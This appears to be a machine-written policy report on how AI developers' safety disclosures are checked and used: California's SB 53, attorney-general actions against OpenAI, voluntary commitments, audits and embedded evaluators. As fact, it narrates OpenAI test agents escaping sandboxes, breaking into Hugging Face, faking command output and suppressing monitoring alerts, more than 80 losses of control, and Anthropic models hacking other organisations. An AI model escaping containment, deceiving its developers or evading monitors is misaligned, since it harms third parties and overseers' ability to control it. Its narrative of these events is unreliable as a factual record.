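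Anthropic's shares now have a daily price, and the SEC's reporting rule for cybersecurity incidents now covers the company. Over several years, researchers could compare how the price moves when Anthropic describes a failure only in a system card and when it also reports one in an SEC filing. The failures in the filings would probably be worse, so researchers would need to compare failures of similar severity. The mine study avoided that problem because the law changed where the same kind of danger order was reported.

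## What regulators and legislators do with safety disclosures

Regulators and legislators can do more in response to a safety report than customers, who can leave, or shareholders, who can sell. They can demand a company's records, take it to court or write a rule that also binds its rivals. For most of this they need something specific to cite, and the company's own published statements are often the easiest to find.

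### How an official can use a specific statement

If a developer states that its hacking agents run in a sealed environment and that staff watch them day and night, an investigator can check this against the network logs and the staff rota. If those records show that agents accessed the internet during a weekend when nobody was on duty, the investigator can conclude the statement was false without deciding what level of safety is adequate.

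An official can also use a safety framework to check whether a model's published score triggered a promised safeguard and whether the company added it. Even a true and candid statement can lead to an inquiry. If a company admits that its staff let a test continue after an alert on 27 June, investigators know which week's messages to request.

Officials also try to use general promises, although these are much harder to build a case on. Florida's Attorney General sued OpenAI in June 2026 under the state's law against deceptive and unfair practices. According to PPC Land, a central part of the case contrasts OpenAI's public messaging, including its mission of benefiting all of humanity, with the harm the state blames on ChatGPT. To win on that point, the state probably has to persuade a court that people understood the mission as a claim about the product, and OpenAI can reply that it is only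 a goal. It would be easier to prove that a specific statement, such as one about a sealed test environment, was false.

### What California's SB 53 requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

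Legislators based the law on the safety frameworks that companies were already publishing. In the opening findings, they note that the major developers had made these frameworks an industry practice, but that some developers' reporting was too patchy to protect the public. So they made the frameworks compulsory and required each company to follow its own. Each framework must cover ten topics, including the company's risk thresholds, its use of outside evaluators, the security of its unreleased model weights, and the dangers of using its own models internally.

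| What a large developer must do | Deadline | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Review every year, and publish major changes within 30 days | Everyone |
| Publish a transparency report on each new model | By the model's release | Everyone |
| Summarise the catastrophic risks of using its models internally | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
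| Report a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | The Office of Emergency Services |
| Report such an incident if it could soon kill or seriously injure someone | 24 hours after discovering the danger | The police or another suitable authority |

The transparency report must summarise the company's tests for catastrophic risk, the results and how far outside evaluators took part. An ordinary system card can serve as the report. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could later compare the redacted and full versions.

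Each company sets its own thresholds and safeguards, and officials enforce what the company wrote. A framework that promises a specific safeguard when a model reaches a specific score gives them much more to enforce than one that promises "appropriate measures".

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it, and it bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will help cause, in a single incident, death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion of property damage. A false claim that a chatbot keeps medical records private would normally fall outside these bans, so officials would have to use general deception law.

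Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. Violations include a missing document, a false statement, an unreported incident or a breach of the company's own framework. For the smallest company with these duties, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, so a single fine will deter little unless the company also loses business when the violation becomes public.

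Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

### Who checks the claims

SB 53 makes companies describe their safety practices, but someone still has to check whether the descriptions are true. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents the law as a division of labour. Companies know most about their own models, so they design the safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. Legislators can then use that evidence to write better rules, instead of guessing now which rules a fast-changing technology will need.

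The law has few provisions for checking what companies disclose. The attorney general can investigate and sue, and the Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it receives. The law also protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation. But it doesn't require any official to inspect companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicts that enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The paper is an advocacy group's argument against copying the law nationally, but the text of the law supports the prediction.

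An earlier version of the bill would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow, according to another analysis by the California State Assembly. The final law only requires a company to describe how it uses third parties. Unlike Brazil's mayors, who could be chosen for an audit by lottery, an AI developer in California can expect a check mainly after someone complains.

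Ziosi and her colleagues accept that California needs to build its capacity to evaluate models. They also list questions the state has yet to settle, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming information about incidents. Of these questions, the level of detail may matter most for enforcement, because if the state accepts vague frameworks, the attorney general will have little to compare with a company's conduct.

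Since the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has moved to OpenAI. The report concerns all three organisations. Hirst, Hossain and a co-author report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

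### The Midas Project's complaints

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tested the law in February 2026, about a month after it took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that this was the first release it was treating as "High" risk for cyberattacks, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

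OpenAI's safety framework required special safeguards for models with high cyber risk, to stop them from deceiving people or hiding their abilities. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project argued OpenAI broke this framework by releasing a model without those safeguards. An outside group could make this accusation only because OpenAI had published both the rule and the model's risk level, which seemed to trigger it.

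OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work by itself for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the system card. OpenAI had found no such autonomy using proxy tests and internal experts, though it had also said it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world's benchmarks for autonomous work, and that a company with unclear rules should clarify them before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and saw no ambiguity.

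SB 53 has a good-faith exception for false statements, so OpenAI's explanation could protect it if officials accused it of misleading people about its compliance. The explanation would help less against a charge of failing to follow its framework, because the law has no such exception for that. A court would still have to decide what the framework meant, and unclear wording would probably help the company on that charge too.

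The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and officials do not seem to have issued any public ruling or penalty in the dispute.

The Midas Project made a similar accusation in September, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian news report based on Fortune's coverage. In May OpenAI had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which committed it to rating each new model from one to three on four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons such as chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The Midas Project found no such ratings in the system cards for GPT-5.6, its preview version or GPT-6 Astra.

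OpenAI disputed this reading. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk. It argued that the newer document only explains how its existing practices meet regulators' requirements. The Midas Project replied that the older framework has no separate category for loss of control, the danger that OpenAI's agents had just demonstrated.

Anyone can easily check that the ratings are missing, which gives officials good reason to ask questions but doesn't prove a violation. If OpenAI never rated the models, it may have broken its framework. If it rated them privately, it may have left required results out of its transparency reports. And if the Preparedness Framework is the one that counts under the law, OpenAI may have done nothing wrong.

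### Why the Hugging Face break-in did not count

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, California concluded that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Kind of incident | Does the break-in fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this causes death or injury | No known death or injury |
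| A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm | No known harm on that scale |
| A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no known death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The deception category excludes behaviour in tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI designed its test to provoke hacking rather than deception, so this exclusion might not apply. METR and Redwood's investigators found that some of the agents also faked command output. But an official would still have to show that the agents were trying to get round OpenAI's controls and that their deception raised the risk of a catastrophe.

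State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier written a broader bill that Newsom vetoed. Wiener told Pho that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake. Even SB 53 might have covered the break-in before late amendments removed some of its wording, depending on which incidents that wording included.

A duty to report the break-in would probably have added little, at least for the public. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and announced the incident the next day, two weeks before a 15-day deadline would have expired on 4 August. The public would not have seen the report, which needed to include only the date, the reason the event qualified, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model.

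An earlier duty to report warning signs could have helped more. OpenAI's staff received a security alert on 27 June. Even if that alert had counted as an incident, the 15-day deadline would have let OpenAI wait until 12 July to report it, when the attack had already begun. The state would have needed the 24-hour deadline to have any chance of intervening.

The narrow definition also affects what legislators will learn. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must send them a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about critical safety incidents. If the office applies the threshold as it did in July, it will leave the best-known AI accident of 2026 out of that report. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to some of the law's definitions every year, but "critical safety incident" is not one of them.

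### From a letter to a lawsuit

State attorneys general turned to laws older than SB 53. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts, from states including Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, told OpenAI to preserve its records of the break-in. They wrote that the company might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, and asked it to stop its internal hacking tests until it could show they were under control.

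The letter shows how officials use published detail. Its 15 signatories requested 11 kinds of record, and at least two requests repeat phrases from OpenAI's announcement, including one about models that had used login details exposed on other public services. They took the number of attacker actions from Hugging Face's technical account. But they also cited evidence OpenAI had not published. Reuters, which had spoken to people familiar with OpenAI's work, was their source for the evidence that the company had ignored warning signs, such as agents' notes on how to escape its restrictions.

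Alabama followed with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information, announced on 24 August in the state Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served his own subpoena later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* describes Bonta's subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into the cybersecurity risks of OpenAI's models.

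Bonta sued on 16 November under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, rather than SB 53. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict control and constant oversight, in sandboxes strong enough to hold them. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and that it broke its own internal policies.

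These assurances are more definite than a safety pledge, although they name no test or number. An official can compare the assurance of "constant oversight" with OpenAI's learning of the attack days after it happened. The company could still argue that it had monitoring but the monitoring failed, so the outcome may depend on exactly what it promised.

Bonta also cited OpenAI's later disclosures, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). One was the company's report in early October that agents working inside OpenAI had suppressed monitoring alerts. Another was its finding, published a month later, that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

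His most striking figure came from OpenAI's admission to his office, rather than from a public disclosure, that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. In one known case, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health statistics portal in June.

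Bonta complains that OpenAI has refused to give details of all these incidents and has answered his subpoenas mostly with blog posts and other public material. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri denies stonewalling. He says the company has briefed Bonta's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. He also points to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published. Apparently, a disclosure can satisfy many readers and still fall well short of what an investigator wants.

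Bonta requests a small penalty for each violation, $2,500 from each defendant. If a court found 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. If it instead counted, for example, one violation for each customer OpenAI misled, the total would be much larger. He also asks the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it operates.

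Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit might also produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side in a lawsuit can demand documents from the other. Myrow adds that a settlement before trial would prevent this. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

### Washington's voluntary accord

Federal officials have fewer rules to enforce. CNA reported in September that one bill before Congress would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as a model's attempt to evade human oversight. Another proposal would let the commerce secretary ask developers for evidence that they were taking reasonable precautions. A company that had published specific test results would have some of that evidence ready, unlike one that had published only pledges.

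On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. California's SB 53 does not require an audit. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company would not break the law merely by failing to keep its promise.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could close part of that gap by using its power to act against inaccurate safety claims, such as a company telling customers that an auditor has approved its controls when none has. Voluntary promises therefore become easier to enforce once companies publish specific claims that they have kept them.

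### Did the detail move officials?

The dates help to show whether officials acted because of OpenAI's disclosures or only after them.

| Date in 2026 | What officials did | What the public already had |
|---|---|---|
| 3 August | Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its records | Short accounts from Hugging Face and OpenAI, and press reports |
| 24 August | Alabama announced a subpoena | Much the same |
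| September | California opened a formal investigation | The long reports that OpenAI, METR and Redwood published on 26 August |
| 30 September | The FTC confirmed an industry-wide investigation | The same reports, and news of further incidents |
| 16 November | California sued OpenAI | OpenAI's October admission about suppressed alerts |

The long reports of 26 August can't have prompted the states' letter or Alabama's subpoena, because both came earlier. What prompted the FTC's investigation is less clear. Myrow describes it as following the Hugging Face incident, while Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. If Axios is right, OpenAI's disclosure can't have prompted the investigation, though Hugging Face's own disclosure five days earlier might have.

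Officials seem to respond more to harm than to detailed disclosures. In February the Midas Project could point to a published rule, a published risk level and a law that connected them, but nobody had been hurt and no official announced any action. The July break-in had an identifiable victim, and 15 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI within two weeks of the break-in's announcement, even though SB 53 did not apply. At least eight states had also sued the company over harm they blame on ChatGPT, including dangerous medical advice, and those cases did not begin with a detailed safety report. Two episodes and a group of lawsuits are not much evidence, and press coverage may also explain the difference, since the break-in received far more of it than the February dispute over a coding model's paperwork.

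Anthropic is a rough comparison, because it also reported that its models had hacked into three other organisations' systems during testing. If a specific admission were enough to bring a lawsuit, California might have sued Anthropic too. Pusateri complains that the state has singled out OpenAI. But the cases differ, because hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in a coordinated attack and the company learned of it from outside. Officials may also be investigating Anthropic without saying so.

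The effect of press coverage is harder to separate from the effect of the harm itself, because journalists write more about accidents with victims. But the coverage clearly gave officials information they would otherwise have lacked in early August, including warning signs that OpenAI did not describe at length until three weeks later.

Published detail probably had more influence on what officials did once they had decided to act. The 15 attorneys general took the wording of some of their requests from it, and Bonta could compare the published assurances with OpenAI's conduct. His nuisance claim does not depend on the disclosures, because it concerns the danger that OpenAI created, whatever the company had published. A legislator drafting a reporting rule might use the details in a similar way. The break-in showed that a definition based on death, injury or a billion dollars of damage can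 miss an attack by hundreds of agents on another company.

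## How AI developers change their disclosures when they can be checked

California based part of its case against OpenAI on the company's statements about itself. A developer that expects officials or researchers to compare its statements with its conduct might keep its promises more carefully, or publish proof that it keeps them. It might also make fewer promises, which would leave the public with less to check.

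### Eight promises to the White House

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to sign eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers, securing the model weights and reporting publicly on what the models can do, but nobody set up a way to check whether the companies kept them.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to answer this question from public documents. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-question pairs and agreed on 76% of them. Vague wording in the commitments caused much of the disagreement.

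A zero means the researchers found no public proof that the company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing anything.

Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% (Apple) to 83% (OpenAI). The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers were already doing more of what they committed to. If so, the commitments partly described what companies were doing anyway. The study has no comparison group, so it can't show what the same companies would have done without signing.

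| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind the score |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-made sound and images | 92% | Several companies make neither and scored without doing anything |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | All 16 companies described what their models can do, but only five published safety tests |
| Research risks to society | 55% | The wording was so broad that almost any useful step counted |
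| Share information about risks | 53% | All 16 belonged to a forum for this, but only two had agreements to share with the US government |
| Attack their own models to find dangers | 35% | Seven companies showed that staff did this, and two covered every danger named |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company showed that it helped the public understand AI |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
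| Secure model weights | 17% or 23% | Ten or eleven companies scored zero |

The last row has two figures because Wang and colleagues list Palantir, a data-analysis company, among the companies with no points for securing weights, but give it full marks in their detailed scores.

They recommend that future commitments state a goal and the evidence that would show a company has met it. They did not test whether companies keep precise promises better than vague ones, and their scores can't show this because a vague promise is easier to satisfy. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Seven companies could show that their staff attacked their own models, but only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had covered all the dangers listed in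 the commitment. The other five failed the more detailed criterion, but the detail did not make their behaviour worse.

To compare vague and precise promises fairly, a researcher would need some companies to sign a vague version of a commitment and similar companies to sign a precise version. No one seems to have done this.

Vague promises also let companies judge their own compliance generously. Meta claimed that publishing documents about its models fulfilled its promise to share information with governments and other companies. Salesforce counted its rewards for reporting security flaws toward its promises, without saying that they covered its AI systems.

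### Asking companies to publish more

The best evidence that scrutiny makes AI developers publish more comes from the index by Wan and colleagues. For the first edition, in 2023, the researchers scored companies on what was already public, and the average was 37 out of 100. For the 2024 edition, they asked companies to send in reports. Fourteen did, and the average rose to 58. Companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, and every company scored in both years revealed some. The request very probably caused these disclosures, since companies made them in reply to it.

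Some disclosures were easy to make, such as that a company had used no human labour to create its training data. More substantially, several companies revealed for the first time how much computing they had used to train their main models.

Some of the improvement was later reversed. Even AI21 Labs, one of the top three scorers in 2025, no longer disclosed its computing, energy use and carbon emissions, as it had in 2024. Five of the largest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) ranked in the middle in 2025. Wan and colleagues think these companies want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a high one. Avoiding a very low score doesn't motivate every developer, since xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

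Users don't seem to reward documentation much either. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counted safety-related words in the documents for the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in the count, and who made the model mattered much more. A word count is a crude measure, because many of these documents contain only general disclaimers that a model may produce harmful content. But if people chose models partly for their safety documents, the popular ones should have mentioned safety more often.

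Private checks can change the safeguards themselves. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) describe how one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. They also report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers unreleased versions of the filters that block dangerous requests. The testers found ways round the filters, and the companies used the results to strengthen their safeguards.

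### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to commit the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic wanted to avoid slowing its development and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

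Transformer, a publication on AI policy, headlined its report "The end of voluntary pauses". There is a real argument against pausing alone. If one careful developer stops while the others continue, the others will still build dangerous models, and the careful developer will have less influence over them. But a promise to stop matters most when the developer has a lot to lose by stopping, as it would in a close race.

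The new condition is also harder for outsiders to check. Under the old policy, they needed to know whether the safeguards were adequate, which was already difficult. Now they would also need to know how far ahead Anthropic was, and the policy gives no number for a "significant" lead.

I doubt that the threat of enforcement was the main reason for the change. Competition explains it well enough, and the fines under California's SB 53, which lets the state fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, are trivial next to the cost of pausing a leading model. The timing does fit the idea that companies promise less once someone can enforce their promises, because SB 53 had taken effect less than two months earlier.

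Anthropic now publishes more about the risks of its models, but has made weaker commitments about what it will do if those risks turn out to be high. Its rewritten policy relies on regular Risk Reports, which set out its evidence about the dangers. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report on the risk of AI automating research, then updated its review to account for planned changes. It expected Anthropic to change the public report to match, and promised to publish another review if other changes affected its opinion.

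### Why a careful company might say less

Developers' lawyers have a reason to prefer vague statements, because regulators can cite specific ones against the company. California's attorney general could cite OpenAI's own count of the times it had lost control of its agents, but a developer that kept no such records would have had no count to give him.

Security is another reason for companies to withhold information. Wang and colleagues accept that describing every protection around model weights would help thieves. But for each of their three questions about weights, at least one company had published something, so the others could probably say more without much danger.

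Charnock and colleagues list similar worries about disclosing details of models that developers use internally, for example to write code or help train the next model. If a developer reveals how it divides its computing power, a competitor might learn of a new model long before its release. Details of the safeguards could help an attacker, or even the model itself, get around them. A company that admits its models work for long periods with little supervision may attract scrutiny from regulators.

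Charnock and colleagues argue these points but don't measure them. They think short public summaries, with the details going to regulators and trusted outsiders, would solve most of the problems. They concede that a regulator might still dislike what it reads.

Incident reports create an additional problem, because an honest company can look worse than a careless one:

published incidents = incidents that happened × share the company notices × share it publishes.

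Suppose a careful developer has 10 incidents, notices 80% of them and publishes all of those, or about eight. A careless developer has 40 incidents, notices 25% of them and publishes a fifth of those, or about two. Anyone who judges safety by the number of published reports will choose the careless developer, which had four times as many incidents.

These numbers are made up, and researchers don't seem to have measured whether an AI developer loses business by reporting more incidents than its rivals. The cyberattack study by Amir and colleagues is the closest evidence, and it suggests that companies hide their worse incidents. To interpret a count of incidents correctly, people need to know how hard the company looks for them and how much it leaves out, and only someone with access to its records can tell them.

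### Auditing what companies can't publish

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors see a developer's confidential information and publish their conclusions, much as financial auditors do. The audits would cover the whole company, including its security and the models it uses internally, because a model can do harm before its release.

They also propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much an audit is worth.

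| Level | What it involves | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best current practice, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | A starting point for all developers of the most capable models |
| 2 | More confidential access, less reliance on the company's word, and a look at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Auditors take still less for granted | Not yet feasible |
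| 4 | Auditors can rule out that the company deceived them about anything important | Not yet feasible |

A buyer who reads that outsiders have "assessed" a model can't currently tell whether they spent two days with a public version or six months with the training records. A published audit level would help. Brundage and colleagues add that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their systems, and want each conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change.

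The paper's other proposals include disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and AI companies. Nobody has tested these rules on AI developers. The pollution experiment in Gujarat tested similar rules, and auditors told the truth more often once plants could no longer choose and pay them. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI and stand to gain if auditing grows.

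Charnock and colleagues suggest specific questions about the models a company uses internally, such as what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, how long the models work without human direction, and whether anyone has tried to make them fool the monitoring systems. A company could answer the first with a percentage, which an auditor could check against its records. California already requires large developers to give the state a summary of the catastrophic risks of internal use, but Charnock and colleagues note that the law doesn't specify what information to disclose.

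METR has tried a voluntary form of checking. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, after each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. The companies approved which confidential information METR could publish. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

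### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

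Anthropic first chose Accenture, a consulting company, for embedded evaluation. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. It also admitted that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. The two companies already ran a joint business group, and Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

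The agreement Anthropic announced with METR in October goes further. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* cites a person familiar with the talks who thought Anthropic had since become more open.

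OpenAI named four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table lists the main terms at both companies.

| Evaluator and company | What it assesses | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices, with six staff | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings |
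| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| METR at OpenAI | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), and possibly its monitoring | OpenAI chose the run, and METR sets priorities within it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months. OpenAI selects the staff they can speak to |
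| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception | Six weeks, with models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish findings |

Critics think OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work, it expects to deepen its relationships with the organisations, and evaluators can ask to speak to other staff.

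Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that OpenAI controls too much of what evaluators investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the article's claims about the restrictions rest mostly on the evaluators' own announcements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators, since nobody forced OpenAI to let them in, but agrees that their access falls short of the pledge. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

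The promise of "employee-level access" was specific enough for critics to compare it with the contracts. OpenAI's description of the programme linked it to the White House accord, whose terms are weaker, and Mowshowitz notes that the description didn't mention Altman's pledge. A company can keep a weaker promise while quietly dropping a stronger one, and people will notice only if they remember both.

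Evaluators' relations with staff may matter as much as their access to computers, because employees know where the problems are. Before it announced the programme, OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right, employees who believe the two will be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

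Apollo's agreement with OpenAI at least makes some of the gaps visible. Apollo will test four claims that evidence can contradict, including that training did not reward models for working against their developers and that no model has tried to do so during internal use. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.
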